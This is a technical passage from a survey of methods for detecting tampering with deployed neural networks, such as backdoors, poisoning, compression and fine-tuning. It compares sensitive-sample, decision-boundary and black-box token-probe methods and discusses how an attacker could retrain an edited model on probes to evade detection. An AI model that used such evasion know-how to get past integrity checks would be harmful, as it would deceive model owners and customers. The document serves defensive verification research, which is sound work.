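A single probe can have a high score and still miss changes in a large part of the network, because changing the weights leading out of an inactive neuron doesn't affect the output. If the neuron is just below the last layer, those weights form a whole column of the last layer's weight matrix, with one entry for each label.

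He and colleagues deal with this by generating a large pool of probes, 100 in the first paper and 500 in the second, and picking a few with the aim of activating as many neurons as possible. Their procedure, Maximum Active-Neuron Cover, first takes the probe that activates the most neurons. It then repeatedly adds the probe that activates the most neurons not yet activated, until it has the number of probes the owner wants. In their illustration, the first probe has activated eight neurons and three candidates would add four, eight and three more, so the procedure takes the second candidate. Finding the best set is computationally hard, but this greedy method always activates at least 63% as many neurons as the best set would.

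To reduce the chance of missing a compressed model to one in 100 million, the owner needs 78 probes picked at random from the pool but only 31 picked for coverage. For one of the traffic-sign attacks described below, the numbers are 14 and 4.

Ten selected probes for the face-recognition model still activated only 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or 80.5%. Changing only the last-layer weights leading out of the other 800 would have left all ten answers exactly the same. The count also includes any neuron with an output above zero, however small, and a barely active neuron passes on almost none of a change to its weights.

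### What the tests found

The two papers tested the same four attacks on three image classifiers:

- A backdoor in VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained to recognise faces. Every input with the trigger got the attacker's label.
- An edit that made a seven-layer traffic-sign classifier misread 98.6% of stop signs as some other sign.
- An edit that made the same classifier read 87.3% of stop signs as a speed limit of 100 km/h.
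- A conversion of a seven-layer classifier of everyday objects from 32-bit to 8-bit weights, which made it four times smaller.

He and colleagues counted a trial as a detection if at least one probe got a different top label from the edited model. They repeated each trial 10,000 times with freshly selected probes. The detection rates in the 2019 version, in percent, are:

| Edit | 1 probe | 2 probes | 3 probes | 5 probes | 8 probes |
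| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor | 94.07 | 99.78 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Stop sign to any other sign | 87.74 | 99.96 | 99.99 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Stop sign to 100 km/h | 97.80 | 99.99 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Compression | 51.07 | 84.44 | 95.28 | 99.17 | 99.96 |

These rates are very high for a tester who sees only labels. But the papers report one edited model for each attack, so the 10,000 trials vary only the probes. The rates therefore show how much luck in choosing probes matters, but give little evidence of how much detection depends on the attacker's edit.

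To get the chance of missing the edit down to 1%, the tester needed 21 ordinary images for the backdoor, 83 and 77 for the two traffic-sign edits, and 126 for the compressed model. With selected probes, the tester needed only two for each of the first three edits and eight for the compressed model. The headline figure of 103 times fewer inputs comes from the second traffic-sign edit at a much stricter target, a one in 100 million chance of a miss, which took 309 ordinary images or three probes.

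If 21 ordinary images are enough to detect the backdoor, it must change the label on roughly one ordinary image in five. By the same calculation, the other edits change about 4% to 6% of labels. All of these edits are easier to notice on ordinary inputs than Tanveer's edit to Phi-2. An owner who could send a couple of dozen requests would have caught the backdoor without special probes.

The 2018 paper also measured how much a richer answer helps. With a single probe, the detection rates in percent were:

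| What the host returns | Backdoor | Stop to any other sign | Stop to 100 km/h | Compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top label | 94.1 | 87.68 | 97.90 | 50.29 |
| Probability of the top label, two decimals | 99.6 | 88.76 | 100.0 | 49.79 |
| All probabilities, one decimal | 99.8 | 88.76 | 100.0 | 54.07 |
| All probabilities, two decimals | 100.0 | 88.76 | 100.0 | 71.21 |
| Top three labels in order | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

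Surprisingly, the top three labels were more useful than rounded probabilities for all the labels. He and colleagues explain that most of the probabilities are so small that they round to zero, and that the compressed model's top probability usually rounds to 100%. A ranked list keeps the order of the second and third labels even when both have tiny probabilities. But two tiny probabilities can easily swap order, so a top-three list may also be the output most likely to change for harmless reasons, such as different hardware. The paper didn't test this.

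In the compression results, adding the top label's probability oddly made detection slightly worse, and much worse with two probes (69.92% against 84.68%). Extra information can't make detection worse for a tester who compares everything, so these figures probably come from comparing the probability alone.

He et al. also tested SSF on random edits, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a randomly chosen share of the weights in a one-layer classifier of 40 people's faces. SSF detected more than 95% of the edits that changed only 1% of the weights. Noise that strong is probably large compared with the weights, so the result shows that SSF can detect changes to a small share of the weights, but not that it can detect small changes.

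An attacker who knows the method could generate their own probes and train the edited model further on them, hoping it will then give the expected answers to the owner's probes. The 2019 version includes a test of this on the two traffic-sign edits, and the extra training made both easier to detect. The chance that a single probe would miss the edit fell from 12.26% to 4.82% for one and from 2.20% to 0.02% for the other. He and colleagues suggest that the extra training moved the model further from the original.

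### Edits that have a direction

The score leaves out the angle between the edit and the gradient. This is justified if the edit is equally likely to point in any direction. For an edit of size $\|\Delta w\|$ spread over $n$ weights, the positive and negative cross terms then cancel on average, and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J(x)\,\Delta w\|^2 = \frac{\|\Delta w\|^2}{n}\,\|J(x)\|_F^2$$

Under this premise, the image with the highest weight sensitivity also has the largest expected squared shift. But a real edit changes the weights in a particular direction, so a different image may shift more.

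The last-layer example from the previous section shows what can go wrong. The edit added (0, 0.2) to the weights that multiply two activations. For a single logit, the sensitivity to those two weights is the sum of the squared activations.

| Input | Activations | Score | Typical shift from a random edit of size 0.2 | Shift from the actual edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt | (3, 0.1) | 9 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
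| Earlier probe | (2, 6) | 40 | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| New probe | (10, 0) | 100 | 1.41 | 0 |

The new probe has the highest score of any input available to the tester, but the edit doesn't change the logit. The triggered prompt scores slightly higher, at 101, but the tester can't find it. A tester who relied on the score alone would pick the only input in the table that doesn't reveal the edit. If the edit had been (0.2, 0) instead, the same probe would have been the best of the three, with a shift of 2.

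Neuron coverage helps here. The probe at (2, 6) activates both neurons and the one at (10, 0) activates only the first, so the greedy selection would take (2, 6) despite its lower score. But coverage can easily fail, because a probe at (10, 0.1) also counts as activating both neurons even though its logit shifts by only 0.02.

More probes don't remove the problem in a large network. In the last layer of the face classifier, 4,096 weights feed a given label. Ten probes give ten lists of activations, and the edits perpendicular to all ten form a space of at least 4,086 dimensions. Because the last layer is linear, the first-order rule is exact there, so no edit in this space, however large, changes that label's logit on any of the ten probes.

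An attacker who hasn't seen the probes can't deliberately choose an edit in that space, and a random edit would almost certainly have some component outside it. But the attacker may get close to it by accident, because an edit designed to leave the outputs on ordinary images unchanged tends to be nearly perpendicular to those images' activations. SSF probes have to stay close to ordinary images, so their activations may be similar. The constraint that hides a probe from the host could therefore also make it less likely to reveal a carefully made edit.

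SSF detected all four targeted attacks in the original tests, so its premise can fail in theory without doing much harm in practice. Those edits were easy cases, though, because ordinary images also revealed them. SSF did less well in the later comparison by Hoque and colleagues. Its probes changed label more often than ordinary images overall (13% of the time against 7%), but less often under four of the six kinds of edit.

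One of those four was quantisation. Rounding errors have almost no preferred direction, so the premise should roughly hold for them, and the premise's failure can't be the whole explanation. Wide margins are a likely second cause. Hoque and colleagues adapted code released by Zecheng He and describe its objective as the size of the gradient of an aggregate of log probabilities over a fixed set of labels, whereas the published formula uses the probabilities themselves.

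This difference matters a lot if the aggregate is a sum. With two labels, the gradient of the summed log probabilities is zero when the labels are tied and largest when the model is certain of one of them. Maximising this gradient would tend to produce images with wide margins, whereas the published formula favours narrow ones. So the poor results may reflect the released code more than the score in the papers.

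The owner can also estimate sensitivity by trial, without computing gradients. One method in *TamperNN* (2019), a paper on detecting tampering in deployed networks, adds a small random amount to every weight of the owner's copy and keeps the test images whose labels change. Random noise has no preferred direction, so the method relies on the same premise as SSF. But because it looks for actual label changes, it automatically takes the margin into account. However, it can only select from images the owner already has.

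### Searching with a constraint solver

Docena, Wahl and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitive Samples Revisited*, looked for any image that meets a set of conditions, rather than searching for a maximum. They used an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The conditions describe the network, the range of images allowed around a natural starting image, the label that the original model should give, and the smallest shift in the logit that counts as a detection.

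One reason for this change is that gradient ascent needs a suitable starting image and a convex search space, meaning that any point on a straight line between two allowed images is also allowed. Without these, the search may settle on a mediocre probe or fail to converge. A solver needs neither, so the owner can add almost any condition that can be written as a formula.

The more important change is that Docena and colleagues look for a probe that reveals a representative edit of a known kind, and build in assumptions about the edit's direction. Ideally, a probe would give a different answer for every possible edited model, but no input can do that, since some edit to the last layer is always perpendicular to the probe's activations. Docena and colleagues avoid the ideal version for another reason, which is that conditions about all possible edits would take a solver too much computation.

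For backdoors, they rely on an earlier observation that installing a trigger raises a few weights and slightly lowers others to compensate. They assume that the largest 30% of the last-layer weights rise by between 0.05 and 0.25, and that the rest stay the same or fall. In the two-weight example, this would mean assuming that the second weight rises and the first does not. The probe at (10, 0) could then never raise the logit, so the solver would reject it. The probe at (2, 6) would pass a threshold of 1 if the assumed rise was 0.2. This solves the problem of direction, but only for attacks that follow the assumed pattern. Docena and colleagues say that a negative result can't guarantee that the served model is intact.

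Docena and colleagues also dispute the claim by He and colleagues (2019) that SSF guarantees zero false positives because a network always computes the same answer from the same weights. They argue that differences in hardware and compilers can change the outputs slightly even when the weights are the same. They therefore treat a difference in output as evidence of an attack only if it reaches a threshold of one percentage point of probability.

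Their tests used small networks that tell speed-limit signs from stop signs in 14 × 14 pixel greyscale images. On the smallest, with 6,751 weights and biases, the solver took about a minute. The backdoor changed the network's answer on the resulting probe by 7.44 percentage points. Switching the weights between 16-bit and 32-bit storage, their stand-in for harmless differences, changed it by less than 0.001 points. Any threshold between the two would work, but the owner has to decide which changes in precision are harmless. He and colleagues, for example, counted a reduction to 8 bits as an attack.

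Larger networks were the main difficulty. Each ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with 60 of them has up to $2^{60}$ combinations for the solver to search. Docena and colleagues ran the training images through the network and recorded what each neuron usually did. They then fixed every neuron to its usual behaviour and tried to solve the resulting, much simpler problem. If that failed, they released the neurons one at a time, starting with the least predictable.

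| Neurons in each hidden layer | Shift on the probe, plain solver | Shift on the probe, with fixed neurons | Time with fixed neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30, 20, 10 | 7.44 points | 12.34 points | 111 s |
| 40, 20, 20 | none found | 83.42 points | 65 s |
| 50, 30, 10 | 5.95 points | 35.20 points | 264 s |
| 50, 30, 20 | none found | 2.49 points | 230 s |
| 60, 40, 20 | none found | 98.59 points | 36 s |
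| 90, 60, 30 | none found | none found | – |

The shifts vary widely because the solver accepts any probe that meets the conditions. All exceed the threshold, and Docena and colleagues argue that a probe needn't be the best possible to be effective. That is true if the owner sees probabilities, as they assume. An owner who sees only labels needs the probability to cross 50%. Since the original network had to label every probe a speed-limit sign, only the shifts of 83 and 99 points are certain to change the label.

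The method handled networks with up to about 15,000 weights and biases but ran out of resources at about 25,000. Docena and colleagues acknowledge that it can't handle modern image classifiers, and suggest that solvers designed for neural networks might work on larger ones.

### Searching with Bayesian optimisation

Kuttichira, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Compromised Models Using Bayesian Optimization*, also maximised the difference between the two models' outputs but used a different search method. They name three difficulties: the owner doesn't know the altered model, an image has very many pixels to adjust, and the objective has many local peaks. Gradient ascent from a natural image climbs the nearest peak, which may be a low one.

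Kuttichira and colleagues' method, called BCD in their released code, first trains a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short list of numbers and the other turns such a list back into an image. It then searches among these lists using *Bayesian optimisation*, which tries a few points, fits a statistical model to the results, and uses that model to decide where to look next. Bayesian optimisation doesn't need gradients, and it can leave a low peak to try a distant region that looks promising. It works well only when there are few numbers to adjust, so the method searches the short lists instead of the images themselves.

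An SSF probe is a particular photograph with small changes, whereas a BCD probe is an image that the autoencoder generates, so it should resemble the training images in general without being close to any one of them. Kuttichira and colleagues aim to find one probe good enough that the owner doesn't need to send many. Their code compares it with a random training image and with VerIDeep, which they label a local optimisation method. They returned to the approach in a 2022 journal article, *Verification of integrity of deployed deep learning models using Bayesian Optimization*.

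The autoencoder helps with the number of pixels and Bayesian optimisation helps with the local peaks, but the owner still doesn't know which way the weights have moved. A better search finds a higher value of the owner's chosen objective. In the two-weight example, a perfect search for the highest weight sensitivity would still choose the probe at (10, 0), where the edit has no effect, over the one at (2, 6).

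## Inputs close to a decision boundary

The searches in the previous section mostly look for an image on which an edit changes the network's scores a lot. An owner who sees only the top label also needs that image to have a narrow margin between its top two scores.

### The smallest edit that changes a label

Suppose the network gives image $x$ the label $a$, and $b$ is the runner-up. The margin is then $m(x) = z_a - z_b$. By the first-order rule, an edit $\Delta w$ changes the margin to roughly

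$$m(x) + \nabla_w m(x) \cdot \Delta w$$

and the label changes when this falls below zero. An edit of a given size shrinks the margin fastest if it points directly against the gradient. It then takes off $\|\nabla_w m(x)\|\,\|\Delta w\|$, so the smallest edit that can change the label has a size of about

$$\rho(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla_w m(x)\|}$$

It takes a weight edit of size 0.2 to change the label of an image with a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 10, but an edit of only 0.01 for an image with a margin of 0.05 and a gradient of length 5. A search that ranked images by gradient alone would pick the first, although the second reveals edits 20 times smaller. If there are more than two labels, the owner has to compute the ratio of margin to gradient length for every rival label and take the smallest, because the third-place label's score may rise faster than the runner-up's.

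The ratio describes the best case for the tester. An edit at an angle $\theta$ to the most efficient direction has to be $1/\cos\theta$ times as large. For a random direction in a network with a million weights, $\cos\theta$ is typically about 0.001, so the second image would need an edit of about 10 rather than 0.01. Ranking images by $\rho$ still makes sense for an owner who doesn't know the edit's direction, since the required edit grows by the same factor, on average, for every image.

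A tester can therefore improve a probe by raising the gradient, shrinking the margin or getting the angle right. SSF mainly raises the gradient, while most of the methods in this section shrink the margin. *SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) is designed to do both. MiSentry (2024) uses examples of edited models to find out which directions matter.

### Images just across a boundary

A *decision boundary* is the set of inputs on which two or more labels tie for first place. The margin is zero there, so the simplest way to get a small $\rho$ is to push an ordinary image just over the boundary.

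BADV, one of the algorithms in *TamperNN*, finds inputs close to a decision boundary with the fast gradient sign method, a standard way to make adversarial examples. The method adds a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ to each pixel or subtracts it, whichever raises the network's error. An attacker wants an $\varepsilon$ large enough to fool the network on most images. On handwritten digits, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a value of 0.25 can cause errors on 97.5% of images. BADV instead starts with a very small $\varepsilon$ and raises it until just enough images have changed label, so those images end up barely across a boundary. For one digit classifier, it stopped at 0.04.

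GRID, another algorithm in *TamperNN*, needs no access to the model. It sets every pixel at random to black or white, producing an image like television static. The rationale is that training fixes the boundaries only around realistic images, and an attacker who wants to preserve accuracy needs to preserve them only there, so boundaries far from the data can move. An edit nearly perpendicular to the gradients of ordinary images need not be perpendicular to the gradients of static. SSF gives up this advantage by keeping its probes close to real photographs, but those probes are less conspicuous than static, which a host would almost certainly notice.

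*TamperNN* tested the algorithms on three small digit classifiers, using quantisation, compression, fine-tuning and the insertion of an ownership watermark as edits. Each edit changed the labels of fewer than 2% of ordinary images. BADV did best on average and GRID came second. On a recurrent network, BADV's probes changed label 86% of the time after watermarking and 79% after compression. The paper also tested GRID on a separate digit classifier with two versions of a backdoor. GRID's probes changed label 45.6% and 45.0% of the time, compared with 5.2% and 5.3% for ordinary images.

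If each probe has a probability $p$ of changing label, and the probes are independent, then $s$ probes detect the edit with probability

$$c = 1 - (1-p)^s$$

For a 99% chance of detection, the owner needs seven probes if $p$ is 0.5 and 459 if it is 0.01. *TamperNN* gives 6 and 458, which fall slightly short of 99%. For the first backdoor, the formula gives eight GRID probes or 86 ordinary images. The formula assumes that probes change independently, but probes near the same stretch of boundary tend to change together, so the owner may need more.

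Some edits could not be detected with any of the images tested. *TamperNN* compressed a digit classifier by setting all weights below a threshold to zero. At a threshold of 0.003, accuracy on the 10,000 test images was exactly the same, and the researchers found no image that distinguished the two models. At 0.004, accuracy moved by 0.02 percentage points, but none of the chosen probes changed label. In five much larger image classifiers, with between 4 and 144 million weights, neither ordinary images nor probes detected the smallest edit. For somewhat larger edits, images that *TamperNN* had selected by perturbing the weights changed label up to 15 times as often as ordinary images. In terms of the ratio, the smallest edits were too small or too badly aligned to change the label of any image the testers had.

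*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) searches for inputs near a decision boundary without using the model's gradients. The test was designed for both a service's owner and its customers to run, and to work even if the model is sealed inside an executable file. Like Kuttichira and colleagues, Wang and colleagues train an autoencoder. They compress a real image into a short code, add random noise to the code, decode the result and get the model's label for it. They keep decoded images that lie closely around the decision boundary, then discard those that don't look smooth and natural.

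The noise goes into the code, so it alters features of the picture rather than individual pixels. Wang and colleagues needed about seven probes per check, and report 100% detection with fewer than ten queries against a range of attacks and compressed models. Generating a large number of probes took 1 second, compared with 300 seconds for earlier methods based on adversarial examples. Speed matters because they want every user to get a fresh set of probes and use it only once, so that a dishonest host can't record the right answers and replay them.

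Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, doubt that generating probes without gradients has much practical value, because the owner has the weights and can pass finished probes to a trusted third party. They add that somebody who generates probes from a model they can't inspect may be using one that an attacker has already edited. This is a danger for a customer working from the public service, but less so in the scheme that Wang and colleagues describe, in which the developer sends the licensed model to a trusted server that generates the probes.

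### Where several labels meet

When an input is near the boundary between two labels, only one other label scores close to the top one. If ten labels are almost tied, a small change to the weights can move any of the other nine into first place, so the change can alter the predicted label in many more ways.

*AID* (2021) uses probes of this kind, which it calls edge-points. According to Bai and colleagues, it searches for images that minimise the variance of the logits, which pushes the network towards a tie between all the labels. To check a network, AID needs only the top label for each probe. It detected eight kinds of edit, including backdoors, poisoning and compression, with at most four edge-points and no false alarms.

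If a probe's margin is close to zero, the harmless hardware differences that Docena and colleagues warned about can also change its label. Their remedy is a threshold on the shift in probability, which an owner who sees only labels cannot measure.

Bai and colleagues let the owner choose how many labels should meet. Their method, IBSF, takes a set $S$ of $K$ labels, by default the $K$ that the network ranks highest on the starting image, and maximises the *partial entropy*

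$$H_S(x) = -\sum_{i \in S} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of label $i$. Entropy is a measure of how undecided the network is, and it is highest when the probabilities are equal. The search is projected gradient ascent, as in SSF, with a limit on how far the image may move from the original. But the objective contains only the network's outputs and no gradients, so the program never has to differentiate a gradient. For ViT-L-32, an image classifier with 306.5 million weights, one probe took 8.4 seconds, against 193 for SSF and 18 for PublicCheck.

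The formula behaves differently when $K$ is 2. Each term $-p \log p$ is largest when $p$ is $1/e$, or about 36.8%. With three or more labels, equal shares of $1/K$ are smaller than that, so the best solution divides all the probability among them. With two, the best solution gives each label 36.8% and leaves 26.4% for the others. The leading pair is still tied, but the other labels don't drop to nearly zero as Bai and colleagues intend. Hoque and colleagues accordingly say the target of $1/K$ holds only for three or more labels.

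#### Why more labels should help

Bai and colleagues offer a proof that sensitivity grows with $K$, the number of tied labels. They define sensitivity as the cross-entropy between the network's probabilities before and after the edit, and assume that edits push the boundary in every direction equally often, so that the average change in each probability is zero. The expected sensitivity then equals the entropy of the original output, which is $\log K$ and is greatest when all the labels tie.

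This proof scores images by cross-entropy, which isn't zero even when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so an image would get the same score if nobody had edited the model. The proof therefore ranks images by how undecided the network is about them, but doesn't show that their labels change more often.

A counting argument gets closer. Suppose $K$ labels are almost tied and the rest are far behind. Suppose also that the edit shifts the $K$ logits by independent random amounts from the same distribution, much larger than the small gaps between them. Each of the $K$ labels is then equally likely to finish first, and the original leader survives with probability $1/K$. The label changes with probability

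$$1 - \frac{1}{K}$$

which is 50% for two labels, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Most of the gain comes early: going from two labels to four adds 25 percentage points, while going from eight to ten adds only 2.5.

The experiments support the direction of this prediction, but not always its size. Bai and colleagues made ten edited models for each of six kinds of edit and tested them on three sets of images. Edits aimed at individual images were the hardest to detect, since they change the model very little. One of these was a targeted attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, which sorts small photographs into ten classes. A single probe detected this edit 35.7% of the time with $K = 2$ and 65.2% with $K = 10$. To be 99% sure of a detection, the owner would need 11 probes with $K = 2$ and five with $K = 10$. Both detection rates are well below the predicted 50% and 90%, probably because such a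 light edit often shifts the logits by less than the gaps that the search left between them.

With two labels, IBSF did not always beat SSF. Against Trojan attacks, a type of backdoor that heavily alters the last layer, SSF's single-probe detection rate was 3.7 percentage points higher than IBSF's on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 points higher on traffic signs. IBSF overtook SSF as $K$ grew. With five probes and a large enough $K$, IBSF detected every edited model in every test.

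Even if ties among more labels are better, Bai and colleagues use ties among fewer than all of them so that the probes vary and an attacker who obtains some can't predict the others. Ten labels allow only one ten-way tie, but 45 two-way ties and 210 four-way ties.

Bai and colleagues tested this by giving the attacker 1,000 probes made with the same method. The attacker trained the edited model until it returned the expected labels on all of them, so those probes no longer detected anything. Fresh probes from the owner still worked, with detection rates only about 10% lower than before. They ran the test on two kinds of edit, with $K$ set to 2 and 6. They attribute the result to the variety of the starting images, which puts each probe near a different part of the boundary.

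### Ties between large logits

IBSF pays no attention to the gradient, so two images with equally small margins count as equally good even if one responds much more strongly to the weights. SDBF looks for *steep* boundaries, where the output changes quickly as the weights change. For the $K$ labels with the highest logits, it minimises

$$\mathrm{Var}(z_S) - \lambda \|z_S\|_2$$

The first term pulls the logits together, which shrinks the margin. The second rewards large logits, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. The Max Boundary Coverage Strategy then spreads the probes over different boundaries.

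One objection to the logit-size term is that it rewards something unrelated to sensitivity. Adding the same constant to every logit can increase the term without changing any probability, any margin or the gradient of the margin. For example, adding 10 to each of three tied logits of 2 raises the length of the logit vector from 3.5 to 20.8 and leaves the variance at zero, so SDBF's objective improves a great deal.

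The supplement to *SDBF* (2025) proves that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. The search can therefore enlarge the logits while keeping the classes tied, so its two terms are compatible. The proof doesn't show that larger logits make a label easier to change.

The supplement also gives a practical reason for not following SSF in maximising the gradient directly. Doing so would require second derivatives, which are slow to compute. Standard software would also sum the outputs of all the images in a batch before differentiating with respect to the weights. This would mix the gradients of different probes, so the program would have to make the probes one at a time. Logit size is a proxy for the gradient that takes less compute.

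Whether it is a good stand-in depends on how the logits become large. The search can change only the image, so it can't add a constant to the logits. The gradient of a logit with respect to the last layer's weights is the list of activations, $h$, so the gradient of the margin between two labels has length $\sqrt{2}\,\|h\|$. To raise a logit, the search must find an image that produces larger activations or activations that line up better with the label's weights.

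Suppose two labels have the weights (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) and no biases. An image with the activations (2, 0) gives both labels a logit of 2, and the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights has length 2.8. An image with the activations (10, 0) gives both a logit of 10, and the length rises to 14.1. Both images have the same softmax output, because the second only adds 8 to each logit, but the second image's margin is five times as sensitive to the last layer's weights. Adding 8 to both biases would raise the logits without changing this gradient, but biases are the same for every image, so they can't cause a difference between images.

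So the objection is correct about the formula but weaker against the search, at least for the last layer. The term can't fix the angle, however. The earlier probe that missed the edit completely, despite its high weight sensitivity, also had activations (10, 0).

*SDBF* also reports supporting experiments in its supplement on how often one probe detected edits to ImageNet classifiers, which sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The table shows these detection rates, in percent, next to the rates that the counting argument predicts. It covers fine-tuning of the last layer and *unlearning*, which removes the influence of some training data.

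| Labels that meet ($K$) | IBSF, fine-tuning | SDBF, fine-tuning | IBSF, unlearning | SDBF, unlearning | $1 - 1/K$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 56.3 | 62.1 | 68.8 | 76.4 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 68.9 | 83.2 | 71.3 | 85.2 | 75.0 |
| 6 | 79.4 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 90.3 | 83.3 |
| 8 | 86.6 | 89.5 | 86.8 | 91.2 | 87.5 |
| 10 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 89.2 | 93.9 | 90.0 |

With four or more labels, IBSF's figures are within about 6 points of the predicted rates. SDBF's are higher throughout, by up to 14 points at $K = 4$ and by 3 to 5 points at $K = 10$. Rates above $1 - 1/K$ are possible because a label outside the chosen group can also be the top prediction, which is more likely when there are 1,000 labels. SDBF does better in this comparison, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the logit-size term, since SDBF also replaces entropy with variance and selects its probes for coverage.

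These detection rates may be specific to fairly strong edits, since probes with nearly tied labels did much worse at detecting last-layer fine-tuning in tests by Hoque and colleagues. Those tests used different networks and datasets, and presumably edits of a different size. The ratio predicts such variation, because detection is nearly certain only when an edit shifts the logits by more than the gaps that remain between them after the search.

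*SDBF* tested its method on two models hardened with *adversarial training*, which teaches a network to give the same label when an attacker alters an image slightly. This training might be expected to remove steep boundaries. The rates fell slightly for inputs near a boundary between two labels, but the method still worked well where three or more labels meet. The search took slightly longer. The suggested explanation is that adversarial training smooths the boundary between the true label and one wrong label but does not specifically target places where three or more meet. The supplement calls this preliminary.

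### Learning from a collection of edited models

All these methods treat every direction of edit as equally likely. Docena and colleagues avoided this by writing down assumptions about how a backdoor changes the weights. MiSentry uses example edits instead. The owner makes a collection of edited copies of the model, and the search alters an image so that the predictions of the original and the copies differ as much as possible. It doesn't look for a decision boundary. An image scores well if the edits in the collection change the network's predictions on it, so the score automatically accounts for the angle between the edit and the gradient.

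MiSentry also restricts the entropy of the original model's output to a range measured on ordinary images, so that the probes look normal to the host. With ten labels, an image on which all of them tie is unusual and has an entropy of 2.30, while an image with 95% of the probability on one label has an entropy of at most 0.31. Hoque and colleagues tested how well the restriction makes probes look normal.

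An image with 95% probability on its top label has a logit margin of at least 2.9, so an edit has to shift the logits a long way before the label changes. Because of this restriction, MiSentry loses much of the advantage of a small margin and must compensate with a large gradient in the right direction.

#### Edits outside the collection

A collection can't contain every possible edit, so the method is useful only if its probes also detect edits outside the collection. In the two-weight example, if the collection contains only edits to the first weight, such as (0.2, 0), the search will prefer the probe at (10, 0), where that edit shifts the logit by 2. The edit (0, 0.2) doesn't change the logit at that probe, so the owner will miss it. If the collection contains only edits to the second weight, the search will choose the probe at (2, 6) instead, and the owner will detect the edit.

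Even a collection with both edits may not be enough. The total shift over the two edits is 2 for the probe at (10, 0) and 1.6 for the probe at (2, 6), so a search that maximizes the total still chooses (10, 0), which misses one of the edits. A search that maximizes the smallest shift would choose (2, 6), and so would an owner adding a second probe to catch the edit the first one missed.

MiSentry uses *meta-learning* to try to improve generalisation. Meta-learning trains on many tasks in order to do well on new ones, and here each edited model is a task. This should help if new edits resemble the old ones. For example, fine-tuning on two different sets of photographs may well move the weights in related directions. There is less reason to expect probes made from fine-tuned models to detect a backdoor designed to keep ordinary outputs the same, since that edit avoids the directions in which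 ordinary fine-tuning shows up.

The available results are mixed. In *SDBF*'s ImageNet tests, a single MiSentry probe did best when the host had swapped in a different architecture, detecting 93.8% of these edits. It did worst on last-layer fine-tuning, detecting 84.9%, compared with 88.7% for IBSF with ten labels. Hoque and colleagues found a much larger gap between the methods. Averaged over six kinds of edit, MiSentry's flip rate was 14 percentage points above that of ordinary images, compared with 39 for IBSF and 42 for SDBF. Poor generalisation could explain part of this gap, but so could the limit on entropy, which would make the probes less sensitive even to edits in the collection.

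A tester can separate the effect of the entropy range from that of the collection of edits by leaving one kind of edit out of the collection and generating probes from the rest. The tester then compares the detection rate on the missing kind with the rate when it is included. The entropy range stays the same in both runs, so any difference comes from the collection. CGCL-codes' *BIV Benchmark*, a research lab's public software for testing integrity checks, has enough variety for this. Its 16 kinds of edit include several forms of fine-tuning and retraining, quantisation, pruning, six data-poisoning attacks, unlearning, online learning, and knowledge distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the original. Leaving out one entry at a time would still be a lenient test, because the entries for fine-tuning the last layer and retraining the last layer probably change the weights in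 similar ways. Leaving out a whole family, such as all the poisoning attacks, would better match the situation of an owner facing an unpublished attack.

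## Prompts on which two next tokens are tied

Most of the image methods need the model's weights or a collection of edited copies, but a customer who pays for access to a language model usually has only its replies. In their paper on token-efficient detection, Chauvin and colleagues designed B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking) for this customer, so it needs no weights, gradients or probabilities.

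B3IT relies on *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the most likely next token. A border input is like an image on a classifier's decision boundary, with the vocabulary's tokens as the labels. The method uses only the first token of each reply, because later tokens depend on earlier ones, which complicates the statistics, and because a one-token reply is the cheapest a customer can buy. The customer can also set the sampling temperature, which the theory behind B3IT shows is important.

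### Telling two token distributions apart

A tester sends the same prompt $n$ times and counts the first tokens of the responses. These tokens come from a distribution $p_0$ if the weights are unedited and from $p_1$ if they have been edited. If the tester knew both distributions, the Neyman–Pearson lemma would give the test that misses the fewest edits at any chosen false-alarm rate. A real tester doesn't know $p_1$, so the performance of this test is an upper limit on what any method can achieve.

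Chauvin and colleagues write the edit as $\epsilon q$, where $q$ is a direction of length one and $\epsilon$ is the size. They let the size shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of requests grows. If the size stayed fixed, enough requests would reveal any edit that changed the probabilities at all, and every such prompt would look equally good in the limit. At the shrinking rate, detection stays somewhere between certain and impossible, and the chance that the ideal test misses the edit approaches

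$$P\big(N(0,1) \le Q_\alpha - \epsilon\sqrt{n}\;\mathrm{SNR}\big), \qquad \mathrm{SNR}^2 = q^\top J_p^\top F^{-1} J_p\, q$$

$N(0,1)$ is a standard normal variable, and $Q_\alpha$ depends only on the false-alarm rate (1.64 for 5%). $J_p$ is the Jacobian of the token probabilities, so the signal $J_p q$ is the change in the probabilities per unit of edit. $F$ is the covariance matrix of a single sampled token, which measures the sampling noise. The prompt, the temperature and the direction of the edit matter only through this signal-to-noise ratio, and halving it quadruples the number of requests the tester needs.

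The formula becomes simpler for a model that ends in a softmax. Let $v = Jq$ list how far each logit moves per unit of edit, and let $\bar v$ be the average of these moves, weighted by the token probabilities. Then

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{1}{T^2} \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2$$

The sum is the variance of the logit changes. An edit that raises every logit by the same amount produces zero variance and no signal, which is correct because the softmax output stays the same. Tokens with almost no probability contribute very little to the variance.

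With only two tokens in play, let $p$ be the probability of the leader and $d$ the change in the gap between the two logits per unit of edit. The edit changes $p$ by $p(1-p)d/T$, and one sampled token has a variance of $p(1-p)$. Squaring the change and dividing by the variance gives

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{d^2}{T^2}\,p(1-p)$$

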